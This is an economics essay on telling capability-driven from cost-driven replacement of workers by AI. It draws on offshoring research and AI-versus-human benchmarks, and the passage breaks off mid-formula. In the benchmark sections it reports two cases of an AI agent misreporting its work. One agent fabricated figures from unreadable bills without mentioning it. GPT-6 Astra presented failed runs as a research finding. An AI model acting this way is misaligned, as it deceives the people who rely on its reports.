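# How to tell whether AI replaces workers for its quality or for its low cost

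## The two reasons for replacing a worker with AI

Firms now use AI systems for work they used to pay people to do, such as answering customers' messages or entering invoices in a ledger. A firm can have two economic reasons for doing this. The AI may do the work at least as well as the person did, or it may do it worse but so cheaply that the firm accepts the lower quality, as some firms did when they moved call centers abroad. Employment data show the same drop in the number of people doing the task in both cases.

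Substitution is *capability-driven* when a firm replaces human work with AI output that is worth at least as much to the firm. It is *cost-driven* when the AI's output is worth less, but the firm adopts it because the money saved exceeds the value lost. Two quantities distinguish these cases. The *quality gap* is the value of the human's output to the firm minus the value of the AI's output on the same task. The *full cost* is everything the firm pays to get usable output, which for AI includes model fees, setup, and checking and fixing its output.

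### The decision rule and the equal-cost test

A firm that wants the most value for its money adopts AI when the saving in full cost is larger than the quality gap. The substitution is capability-driven if the gap is zero or negative, and cost-driven if the gap is positive.

Take a firm that answers customer messages. A reply written by a person is worth $6 to the firm, in customers kept and complaints avoided, and costs $4. An AI reply is worth $5 and has a full cost of $1. AI saves the firm $3 per reply and loses it $1 in quality, so the firm switches, and its net value per reply rises from $2 to $4. If the AI reply also cost $4, the firm would net $1 from it, compared with $2 from the person's reply, and would keep the person. The *equal-cost test* is whether the firm would still choose AI if AI's full cost were the same as the worker's. Here it would not, so the substitution is cost-driven.

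If the AI reply is worth $6.50 instead, perhaps because it arrives within seconds at any hour, the firm still adopts AI, but the result of the test changes.

| | Human reply | AI reply worth $5 | AI reply worth $6.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the firm | $6.00 | $5.00 | $6.50 |
| Full cost | $4.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Net value | $2.00 | $4.00 | $5.50 |
| Quality gap | | $1.00 | −$0.50 |
| Net value if the cost were $4 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $2.50 |

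The test measures only the sign of the gap, not its size. Health economists face the same problem with treatments that are cheaper and somewhat less effective than standard care, which they call "decrementally cost-effective". *Decrementally cost-effective health technologies in non-inferiority studies* (Darlington, Scarica and colleagues, 2022) found 107 of them in the literature since 2005. Where the reviewers could calculate it, the saving for each year of healthy life lost ranged from about €150 to more than €5 million. The treatments therefore range from terrible bargains to ones that sacrifice almost no health for the money they save. Cost-driven substitution by AI could well vary as widely, so a finding of a positive gap should include an estimate of its size.

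Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers one way to quantify the trade-off between time saved and quality without first deciding what quality is worth. He calculates a break-even defect cost, the time lost per undetected error at which an AI tool stops saving time overall. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks breaks even at 18 divided by 0.03, or 600 minutes per error. If errors take a firm 100 minutes to fix, its quality gap is 3 minutes per task and it should adopt the tool. If they take 1,000 minutes, the gap is 30 minutes and it should not. The quality gap therefore depends on how long the firm takes to fix an error as well as on the tool.

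### What counts as cost and what counts as quality

An estimate of the saving should include more than a wage and the price of a model. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) collects price guides for call-center work. A human agent in India costs roughly 8 to 20 rupees a minute with overheads. The cheapest voice AI costs 0.4 to 2 rupees, but that price excludes integration, support and the calls the AI has to pass to a person. A managed service ready for real use costs 4 to 9 rupees. These are rough industry figures, but it is plausible that AI looks many times cheaper at its bare price and that its price range slightly overlaps with the human agent's once more of the full cost is counted.

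Volume also affects whether a firm replaces its staff. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that spreads the fixed cost of an AI system over all its uses. Suppose the system costs $100,000 to set up and 90 cents per reply to run. Over a million replies, setup adds 10 cents to each, which gives the full cost of $1 used in the example. Over 40,000 replies, setup adds $2.50 to each, so the full cost is $3.40 and a firm that values the AI reply at $5 keeps its staff.

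Errors are harder to classify because they can count as either a cost or a loss of value. Banerjee and colleagues add the risk of unreliable output, legal trouble and damaged reputation to the cost of the AI. This choice doesn't affect the decision to adopt, since a dollar of expected damage counts the same whether the firm adds it to cost or subtracts it from value, but it can change the result of the equal-cost test. Suppose the $5 reply would be worth $6 without errors that cost the firm a dollar on average. If the firm counts that dollar as a cost, the quality gap is zero and the substitution is capability-driven, but if it counts the dollar as lost value, the substitution is cost-driven. Under the definitions above, errors that the firm catches and repairs before anyone uses the output belong to full cost, and errors that get through belong to the quality gap.

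An AI whose first drafts are poor can still be a case of capability-driven substitution, if checking and repair bring the final output up to the human standard and the total cost is still lower than for human work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) bases its whole model on this assumption. The firm pays for computing, retries, review and correction until the AI's result is acceptable, so the human and AI methods "deliver the same accepted output". Cost-driven substitution cannot happen in such a model, because the firm always pays to fix quality problems. Real firms can also check less and ship a worse result.

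### What adoption reveals

An outsider who sees the firm adopt AI learns only that the quality gap is smaller than the saving. In the example the saving is $3, so the AI reply must be worth more than $3 to the firm, but it might be worth $3.10 or $6.50.

For a firm to gain by switching to AI, the AI reply must be worth more than the person's net value of $2 plus the AI's full cost. If the AI costs $3.90, adoption implies that its reply is worth more than $5.90, which is nearly what the person's reply is worth. If it costs 10 cents, adoption implies only a value above $2.10. So the cheaper the AI, the less anyone can infer about its quality from its adoption. Adoption alone shows that a firm chose AI for its quality only when the AI costs at least as much as the person, since the firm must then think the AI's output is better.

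Standard economic models do not help distinguish the two reasons, because they were not built to separate price from quality. In the task model that Restrepo (2023) reviews in *Automation*, a firm automates a task when the machine's cost per unit of the task is below the worker's. That cost is price divided by productivity, so halving the machine's price has the same effect as doubling its output. Restrepo assumes that machine and worker are perfect substitutes within the task, but notes that one could relax this for dealings with customers, some of whom might prefer a human. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, likewise model better technology as a fall in its quality-adjusted price. They point out that a customer-service chatbot with modest capabilities will still reduce demand for human agents. This simplification is sensible for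 predicting employment, but it does not show whether quality or low cost caused the job loss.

All of this assumes that the firm knows what the AI's output is worth, and it may not. The payments company Klarna moved much of its customer service to AI, and in May 2025 its chief executive said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that lower quality was the result (Fortune, 2025). If a firm expects a reply worth $5 and gets one worth $2.50, it nets $1.50 where it used to net $2. This is a mistake rather than either kind of substitution, because the saving did not exceed the loss in value. From outside, it looks like cost-driven substitution until the firm changes course.

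### Regime and trigger

The question about the *regime* is whether there is a quality gap now, and the question about the *trigger* is what changed to make the firm adopt AI this year rather than last year. People often answer one as if it were the other.

Suppose the AI reply was worth $2 last year, at the same full cost of $1. It netted $1, compared with $2 for the person's reply, so the firm kept its staff. This year a better model raises the value to $5, and the firm switches. A gain in capability triggered the switch, but the substitution is cost-driven because the AI reply is still worth a dollar less than a person's. A price cut can likewise trigger capability-driven substitution. If an AI reply is worth $6.50 but costs $5, it nets only $1.50, and the firm waits. When the full cost falls to $1, the firm switches to a reply that is worth more than a person's. A higher wage can also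 trigger the switch, with no change in the AI.

Esposito and Zhang's model shows why outsiders have trouble telling what triggered a firm's decision to automate. Suppose a task takes a person an hour at a wage of $20, and the AI's version needs a fifth of an hour of human review, which costs $4. The firm automates if the computing costs no more than $16. Better AI needs less computing per acceptable result, so doubling its efficiency lowers the cost of a task as much as halving the price of computing does. Either change moves the same tasks from people to machines. A higher wage also moves tasks to machines, because it raises the $16 limit.

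The reason for replacing a worker matters most if the cost of AI later rises. If the cost of the $5 reply rises from $1 to more than $3, the firm does better with the person, even though the person costs $4. With the $6.50 reply, the firm does better with AI until its cost passes $4.50. Cost-driven substitution can therefore reverse while AI is still cheaper than the person, whereas capability-driven substitution reverses only once AI costs more. Call centers may face such a rise in cost. Ravindran and colleagues report a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030, as vendors stop subsidizing their prices, resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore human agents cost.

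Ravindran and colleagues also use the terms "cost-driven" and "capability-driven" automation, but they mean something closer to what triggers adoption, so the shared terms can mislead. They call automation capability-driven when it is adopted because AI can now do work that was difficult to automate before. Their leading example of cost-driven automation is cheap voice AI for password resets and order queries. But if the AI handles a password reset as well as an agent would, that case is capability-driven under the equal-cost test.

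### Quality for the firm and quality for the customer

The quality gap measures value to the firm, because the firm decides whether to replace the worker. A worse reply hurts the firm only if it leads to lost sales, refunds, complaints or a damaged reputation. Customers may lose much more than the firm does.

There are two common reasons for the difference. The first is that some customers cannot see the loss. A person who gets wrong advice about a tax form or an insurance claim may never find out, or may find out years later and not connect it with the advice. In Lijo's model of checking, an uncaught error has a cost downstream, "paid by someone, often someone else". The second is that other customers see the loss but cannot easily leave, because they are in the middle of a contract or the company has no rival. A phone company with such customers might lose 5 cents of value per reply while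 they lose $2 worth of time and patience.

Substitution can therefore be capability-driven and still leave customers worse off. If the AI's replies annoy customers who stay anyway, but are more consistent in ways the company values, the company would choose AI even at equal cost. This also means that customer surveys and expert grades don't measure the quality gap directly. They can show that output got worse, but someone still has to work out how much of the loss reaches the firm and how soon. A firm that loses customers slowly may see no gap for a year or two.

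### So-so automation

A related idea, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is *so-so automation*, which displaces workers but raises productivity little. The usual examples are self-checkout and automated phone menus. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) describes it as what Acemoglu fears most from AI, more than systems powerful enough to take everyone's job, which would at least make the economy far more productive.

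In Restrepo's review, "so-so automation" means automation that brings small cost savings, either because the machine is not very productive or because the workers it replaces are not scarce. It is easy to confuse with cost-driven substitution because many people find the examples of so-so automation worse than a human cashier or operator. MIT Sloan adds slightly to the confusion with a broader definition of so-so technologies as ones that bring little gain in productivity "or quality of service".

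On that meaning, whether automation is so-so depends on how much of the saving is left after subtracting the quality gap, while whether substitution is cost-driven depends only on whether there is a gap. The $5 reply is cost-driven but not so-so, since the firm's net value doubles. An AI reply worth exactly $6 at a full cost of $3.90 has no quality gap, so it is capability-driven, but it is also very so-so, because the firm gains only 10 cents and a person loses the work. A reply worth $3.10 at a cost of $1 is both cost-driven and so-so, because the quality gap cancels $2.90 of the $3 saving. Such cases may be common, since a large quality gap tends to leave a small gain, but neither label implies the other.

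### Exposure measures and difference-in-differences

Most research on AI and jobs relies on two tools. One is the *exposure measure*, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for. The best known comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Raters marked a work task as exposed if a language model, alone or with added software, could cut the time it takes by at least half at equivalent quality, meaning that the person receiving the output "would not notice or care". In 2026 the AI company Anthropic combined these scores with records of what people use its Claude models for. The scores implied that AI could speed up tasks making up 94 percent of computer and mathematical work, while actual use of Claude covered 33 percent.

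*Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. If employment falls by 5 percent in highly exposed occupations and by 2 percent in the rest, researchers using this method attribute the 3-point difference to AI. That is correct only if employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI, and there is reason to doubt this. Hampole and colleagues found that firms using more AI were larger, more productive and higher-paying than others, so a simple comparison of adopters with other firms mixes the effect of AI with the effects of these differences.

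Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure only how many jobs AI displaced, so it would be the same for the $5 reply and the $6.50 reply. Banerjee and colleagues treat exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages. The firm's reason for replacing a worker belongs to the adoption stage, which neither an exposure score nor a payroll count measures.

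Exposure scores can also miss cost-driven substitution. The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues counts a task as unexposed if AI lowers the quality of the work, and newer papers such as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) keep that rule. The original ratings also date from early 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise with three newer models as raters, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. If firms replace people with worse but cheap AI on tasks rated as unexposed, the affected occupations are in the comparison group. Their job losses make that group look weaker, which shrinks the estimated effect of AI. The size of this reduction depends on how often firms accept worse results, which exposure scores don't measure.

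## What offshoring did to service quality

Research on offshoring has found that customer service got worse on average, but moving the work to an outside company may have mattered as much as moving it abroad. These findings partly support a common comparison between AI and the call centers that North American firms moved to India and the Philippines in the early 2000s. People who make this comparison assume that the firms accepted worse service because it saved money, which would make offshoring a clear case of replacing workers for low cost.

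### The main study of customer satisfaction

Whitaker, Krishnan and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Customer Service Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?*, followed 150 North American firms and business units from 1998 to 2006. They measured quality with the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which scores each firm from 0 to 100 using yearly interviews with about 250 of its customers. No law requires firms to report offshoring, so the lead author went through at least 60,000 news articles and recorded which firms had moved work abroad and when. He separated customer service, or the "front office", from "back-office" functions such as IT and accounting.

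The table gives the estimated difference in satisfaction, in index points, between firms that used each practice and firms that did not. Standard errors are in parentheses. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Practice | Firms | All years | Service firms | Manufacturers | 1998–2002 | 2003–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, outside vendor abroad | 32 | −1.25 (0.40) | −0.60 (0.58) | −1.66 (0.54) | −0.83 (1.22) | −0.60 (0.51) |
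| Customer service, outside vendor at home | 51 | −0.62 (0.38) | −0.99 (0.53) | −0.55 (0.52) | −2.42 (0.83) | −1.33 (0.55) |
| Customer service, firm's own center abroad | 4 | 0.09 (0.90) | 4.02 (2.77) | −0.59 (0.82) | −0.77 (1.98) | 0.04 (1.75) |
| Back office, outside vendor abroad | 89 | −0.29 (0.26) | −0.50 (0.38) | −0.45 (0.31) | −0.92 (0.42) | −0.39 (0.45) |
| Back office, firm's own center abroad | 24 | 0.08 (0.42) | 1.53 (0.75) | −0.75 (0.47) | 0.20 (0.96) | −0.27 (0.70) |

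Firms that outsourced customer service abroad scored 1.25 points lower. The average score was 75.4 with a standard deviation of 6.6, so the loss is about a fifth of a standard deviation. At the rate scores generally rose over the period, making up the loss would take between six and seven years.

That is a small loss, but the index covers satisfaction with everything the firm sells, and many customers never call. If one customer in ten calls in a given year and offshoring lowers those callers' satisfaction by 12 points, the firm's score falls by only 1.2. Surveys of callers show much larger differences. Quality Digest's *Issue Resolution and Offshoring Affect Call-Center Customer Satisfaction* (2007) reports a finding by the consultancy CFI Group that callers who thought the call center was abroad rated it 26 points lower on a 100-point scale. This probably overstates offshoring's effect,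 because the callers were guessing, and a bad call may lead someone to guess that the agent was abroad. Some callers also dislike offshoring itself. *Offshore outsourcing of customer services* (Sharma, 2012) links customers' ratings of offshore service to their ethnocentrism.

Errors in the news data probably push the estimates toward zero, because mislabeled firms make the two groups look more alike than they are. When Whitaker and colleagues asked India's software trade association which firms were offshoring to India in 2005, its records agreed with theirs for 80 percent of firms.

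### Results that complicate the comparison

Customer satisfaction was also 0.62 points lower at firms that outsourced customer service within North America, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that customers were reacting to outsourcing rather than to distance. They add that firms with their own centers abroad had no loss, but there were only four such firms, and the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.9. The estimated loss is twice as large for vendors abroad as for vendors at home, but the margin of error is wide enough that distance could have added nothing or doubled the loss.

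Outsourcing alone could plausibly hurt service quality. In a 2008 Wall Street Journal article, *How Offshore Outsourcing Affects Customer Satisfaction*, the researchers explain that firms sometimes withheld full customer histories from their vendors or did not let them grant credits. A chatbot that cannot see a customer's account or issue a refund has the same problem, however good the model is, and the firm can fix it without waiting for better AI. The result also affects which baseline to use. If AI replaces a call center that the firm outsourced years ago, it may match that call center's quality even though customers got better service before the outsourcing.

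The loss from outsourcing customer service abroad was 1.66 points for manufacturers and 0.60 points for service firms, but the figure for service firms was not statistically significant. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that customers accept an offshore agent when the call is how they get the service, as in banking, but are less patient when they call about a broken product. This may be right, but the range for service firms runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.5. That range includes the manufacturers' figure, so we can't conclude that service firms escaped the loss.

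The estimate for back-office work sent to vendors abroad went from −0.92 in the first half of the period to −0.39, no longer significant, in the second. The researchers interpret this as improvement and suggest that firms may have expected customer service to improve in the same way. The evidence for improvement is weak, because estimates this imprecise would often differ by half a point by chance. The data show almost nothing about a trend for customer service, since only six firms had started sending it abroad by 2002.

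### How the finding changed between versions

The researchers first found the opposite. *Does Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?* (Whitaker, Krishnan and Fornell, 2006) studied 68 firms from 1997 to 2004 and used a single yes-or-no variable for any kind of offshoring. Firms that offshored had higher perceived quality and perceived value, and slightly higher customer satisfaction.

By 2008, the researchers had data on 154 firms and had separated the front office from the back office. A University of Michigan press release, *Offshoring* (2008), reported that offshoring customer service lowered satisfaction, while offshoring the back office was associated with higher perceived quality. The researchers then added domestic outsourcing as a comparison. A later University of Michigan release, also titled *Offshoring*, reported similar declines from outsourcing at home and abroad, and no decline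 from outsourcing the back office.

The samples also changed between versions, which may have helped flip the sign. But the split is a likely reason, because far more firms offshored back-office work than customer service, so a pooled variable mostly reflects the back office. A study that records only whether a firm "uses AI" could miss a decline in customer service for the same reason.

### Why firms continued

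Whitaker and colleagues cite savings of 25 to 30 percent of the total cost of customer service. Other costs offset part of the larger saving in wages. Sun and Li (2007), in *Learning and Acting Upon Customer Information*, analyzed 9,643 calls to an American internet provider in 2003. A minute of an offshore agent's time cost about half as much as an onshore minute, but technical calls took 36 minutes offshore and 22 onshore, so the firm saved only about 19 percent on each. Billing and other transactional calls took 44 minutes offshore and 6 onshore, which made them more than three times as expensive offshore. That offshore figure comes from only about 50 calls. Offshore agents had less authority to make decisions and had to pass more cases to supervisors.

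The provider also lost 17 percent of the customers whom offshore centers often served, compared with 12 percent of those served onshore. Each customer paid about $44 a month. The firm sent each call to whichever available agent had the lowest expected labor cost. In Sun and Li's simulations, a rule that also accounted for how each customer would react halved attrition and lowered service costs. So some of the firm's quality loss was a mistake in the sense of the previous section, since the firm could have had better service for less money.

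Many dissatisfied customers stay with a firm. Whitaker and colleagues note that customers who leave lose frequent-flier miles and credit card rewards, and cite a survey in which 81 percent of customers disapproved of offshored service but only 16 percent were boycotting a firm over it. Such switching costs shrink the quality gap even when the service is just as bad. Firms may also have expected vendors to learn and customers to get used to foreign agents. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers inferred them, because the data don't include what managers were thinking.

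Stock prices give a rough measure of whether investors expected the saving to exceed the loss. *The Effect of CRM Outsourcing on Shareholder Value* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2013) examined 158 announcements that a firm was outsourcing customer service or sales, at home or abroad. Share prices fell by an average of 0.28 percent relative to what the market predicted, but they rose in 51 percent of cases. *The performance implications of outsourcing customer support to service providers*, a 2014 study of similar announcements, also found losses at about half of firms. It found that sending support to emerging economies was less beneficial when the work involved personal contact or a lot of knowledge.

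Kalaignanam and colleagues partly separated the saving from the quality loss. Investors reacted better when the vendor's country was poorer, which means lower wages, and worse when its culture was more distant, which should make service harder. Researchers could study AI in a similar way. They could compare firms that do similar work but save different amounts by using AI, and then compare firms that save similar amounts but use AI for work it does better or worse.

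### Reversals and the gap over time

Some firms brought the work back. Delta Air Lines hired the Indian company Wipro in 2002 to handle reservation calls and expected to save about $25 million a year, according to domain-b's *Delta pulls back call-centre jobs from Wipro* (2009). Delta stopped sending calls to India in early 2009 after years of complaints, but The Washington Times (2009) reported that it kept centers in Jamaica and South Africa. The financial crisis was also reducing call volume, so complaints may not have been the only reason. ICMI's *Major Airlines Bring Call Centers Back to the U.S* reports that Delta planned to end the South African calls in 2011 and US Airways planned to close a Manila center it had opened to cut costs in 2004.

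Callers' reports suggest that the retreat from offshoring went beyond a few airlines. According to Quality Digest's *Survey* (2010), the share who said an offshore agent had handled their latest call fell from 15 percent in 2008 to 9 percent in 2010. But companies often left work offshore even when it went badly. In *The reshoring of business services*, Elia and Piscitello (2017) found that companies tended to relocate poorly performing work if they had offshored it to reach new markets, but not necessarily if they had offshored it for efficiency. The savings may still have exceeded the losses, so a lack of reversals doesn't show that quality held up.

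CFI Group's surveys do not show steady improvement either. The gap between onshore and offshore centers was 26 points in 2007 and 16 in the next survey, when onshore centers scored 75 and offshore centers 59 (Government Technology, *Offshore Call Centers Improve But Fall Short*). It was 21 points in 2010, with scores of 79 and 58 (Connections Magazine, *Offshore Call Center Usage Decreases*), and 18 points in 2011, with scores of 78 and 60 (Cantor, 2012, *FCR & Call Center Outsourcing*).

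### The pattern to look for in AI data

If firms are adopting AI for the same reasons they moved call centers abroad, a researcher should expect roughly the following:

- Quality falls visibly in customer-facing work. Surveys of people who dealt with the AI should show this much more clearly than surveys of all the firm's customers.
- Customers notice little or no loss in back-office work. This doesn't mean that there is none, because customers rarely see a miscoded invoice, so a researcher would also need error rates and time spent on corrections.
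- Some firms reverse, mostly in part and after a delay. Delta took about six years and first withdrew from one country. Klarna's change of course on AI customer service came much sooner.
- The gap narrows as firms learn which work to hand over and how. Of the four predictions, this has the least support from offshoring.

No single item on this list is enough to show that a firm replaced workers with AI to cut costs. For instance, satisfaction can fall because customers dislike talking to a machine, even if its answers are as good as a person's. That dislike still counts toward the quality gap if the firm loses business because of it, but better answers alone won't fix it. If satisfaction and error rates both hold steady in customer-facing work, with the same customers and the same mix of questions, the comparison with offshoring probably doesn't apply there.

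### Where AI differs from offshoring

AI can save much more than offshoring. In the previous section's example, a person's reply costs $4 and is worth $6. An offshore center that saves 30 percent, or $1.20, is worth using only if its reply is worth more than $4.80, while AI that saves $3 is worth using if its reply is worth more than $3. Firms could therefore rationally accept a much bigger loss of quality from AI than they did from offshoring, and they would have less reason to return to human workers. The Indian price guides that Ravindran and colleagues collected suggest that the saving is real but smaller than in this example. The midpoint price for a managed voice AI service is a little under half that for a human agent in India, who is already the cheap option for an American firm.

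AI also improves faster than offshore service did. Offshore vendors had years to train staff, but the gap in callers' ratings was still 18 points in 2011. AI vendors release new models every few months, so a yearly satisfaction score may average over several of them. If a firm adopts AI when an AI reply is worth $5, and an update raises this to $6.50, the substitution changes from cost-driven to capability-driven without any new decision by the firm. A measurement of AI quality therefore needs a date and a model version, because the firm may no longer use the system that was measured.

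Finally, copies of an AI model do not differ in skill as workers do. Whitaker and colleagues describe "replicate fade", in which a vendor's best people train at the client's headquarters and then train others, who train others, until the agents answering calls are much less skilled. Copying a model causes no such decline, but the copies all have the same faults. If a model applies a refund rule incorrectly, it will tend to do so for every customer who asks, whereas a call center with hundreds of agents will usually have some who get it right. Ten thousand replies from one chatbot can therefore measure that chatbot's quality precisely, but they are closer to a single observation of AI customer service in general.

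## Comparing AI and human work on the same tasks

The offshoring studies compared different firms, or different calls to one firm, so some of the differences in quality came from the customers and their problems. Researchers can compare AI with people more directly by giving both the same tasks, having judges compare the results without knowing who produced them, and recording the full cost of each. The judges' ratings are evidence about the quality gap, and the difference in cost is the saving.

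Most studies that compare AI and human work on the same tasks report an *acceptance rate*, the share of AI outputs that a client or expert judges to be as good as a professional's. In the best-known studies, this rate has ranged from under 1 percent to 74 percent. The range is partly due to some studies testing better models, and much of the rest is due to differences in how the studies were designed.

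### Choosing the tasks, the standard and the judges

The most important choice is whose work to compare with the AI's. Suppose a reply to a customer is worth $8 to the firm when an expert writes it, $6 when an average agent does, and $5 when the agent the firm would actually replace does. An AI reply worth $5.50 is worth less than the first two and more than the third. Only the third comparison matters for the equal-cost test, because the firm is choosing between the AI and that agent. Researchers can rarely get that agent's work, so they usually hire experienced professionals instead.

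The result also depends on who judges the work. An expert will notice a wrong tax treatment that a client would miss, while a client may care more about speed or tone.

Researchers also have to choose whether to compare AI and humans on whole projects or on single steps. An AI that can do eight of a project's ten steps fails every whole project, yet a firm could use it to save a lot of labor. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from data analysis. An AI agent, meaning a system that works through a task using software, failed because it could not navigate the files. After a person gathered the files, the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7 percent faster than a human worker alone.

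### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

The two best-known comparisons gave very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote or writing up an insurance investigation. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabeled human and AI results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied the human result 47.6 percent of the time. The comparison was not perfectly blind, since some models had a recognizable style and Grok sometimes named itself.

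*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of which people had done for pay through Upwork. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether it met the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. These projects were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2 percent of the total value.

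Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* compared the two tests in February 2026, when the top scores were still 74 percent and 4 percent.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, 3D models, audio |
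| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Human standard | Professionals averaging 14 years' experience | The freelancer's finished work |
| Judges' decision | Which result is better, or a tie | Whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good |
| Best result in the original study | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best result in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The type of output probably explains most of the difference. Models are better at text than at video or 3D design. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators could not inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, which skews their sample toward visual work. Scale AI, which helped build the index, found that agents did best when creating something new from a simple prompt and worst when editing existing material to a precise brief. In one project, an agent had to change the cut of a diamond in a picture of a ring.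 It ignored the picture and submitted images of two new rings that did not match each other.

Project length is a less convincing explanation. GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports no such fall on the Remote Labor Index. Models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, yet they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours.

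So neither figure is a general acceptance rate for AI. GDPval is the better guide for firms that buy market reports, and the Remote Labor Index is the better guide for firms that buy product animations.

Scores on the index have also risen quickly. By mid-2026, they had reached 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for that model, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better test conditions account for some of the increase. The first agents had one hour per project, while the mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticized their drafts. But Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4 percent after an earlier upgrade to the software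 and time limits, so better models were probably the main cause. A result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of why a firm adopted AI in late 2026.

### Cheaper but worse

Two other studies found the pattern that would lead to cost-driven substitution, with AI doing worse work for much less money.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, tested five Chinese models on 100 office tasks that a firm in China might give a junior worker or intern. The tasks took people 2.3 hours on average and had an estimated market price of $6.86. Code scored each finished file from 0 to 100 against detailed requirements and gave a zero to any file that failed a basic check of whether it was usable.

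| | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best human submission | 27.79 | $6.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | $1.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | $0.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | $0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | $0.61 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | $1.76 |

Qwen3.7-Plus saves $6.64 per task, or 97 percent. A firm that used its files without repairing them should adopt it if the lower quality costs the firm less than $6.64 per task. The scores don't show whether it does, because nobody knows what ten points are worth to an employer. They also somewhat exaggerate the gap between human and AI work, because at least two people did each task and the researchers kept the best result, whereas a firm gets whatever its one junior worker produces. Even these selected human files scored zero on 29 percent of tasks, so the scoring may be stricter than employers would be. The five models were also not the strongest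 available in 2026.

Wang and colleagues compared 48 freelancers with four AI agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task. The agents took 88.3 percent less time on tasks that both groups completed successfully, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers'. Some failures were hard to notice. One agent that could not read scanned bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

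The same study found that freelancers who used AI for one step of a task were 24.3 percent faster than those who worked without it, while those who handed AI the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to check and debug its work. The second figure is weak evidence because it rests on roughly three people. About a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI, and a quarter of those used it for the whole task. Wang and colleagues add that these people may have been less skilled to begin with. The agents also date from 2025, so the measured quality gap is out of date, though AI work may still be as hard to check.

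### Results below and above the human standard

The research organization Epoch AI came closer to testing AI against the worker it would replace, because it used its own work and its own standards for staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October, in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements an employee would have to meet. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted them. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs could not return an answer, and it presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying.

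*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's test probably makes AI look slightly worse than it is at Epoch's work as a whole. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always show a gap between AI and human work.

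On other work, AI has outperformed professionals. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro, which had the top GDPval score in February 2026, beat the professional's work in 60 percent of comparisons and tied in another 14 percent. A firm that agreed with those judges would choose the AI even at equal cost, unless the 26 percent of results that lost did more harm than the better ones did good. The substitution would then be capability-driven. But Brand and Burnham could not tell whether the judges assessed the work as paying customers would or responded to superficial features.

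### The cost of using AI with checking

Most of these comparisons treat the AI's output as final, but a firm can also check each output and have a person redo the bad ones. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what this costs.

Let *a* be the cost of running the model on a task, *r* the cost of having a person review the result, and *h* the cost of having a person do the whole task. The reviewer accepts the AI's work with probability *p*. Otherwise a person does the task from the beginning. The firm always pays *a* and *r*, and pays *h* in a share 1 − *p* of cases, so the expected cost per task is

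*a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*

This is less than *h* when *a* + *r* is less than *ph*, or

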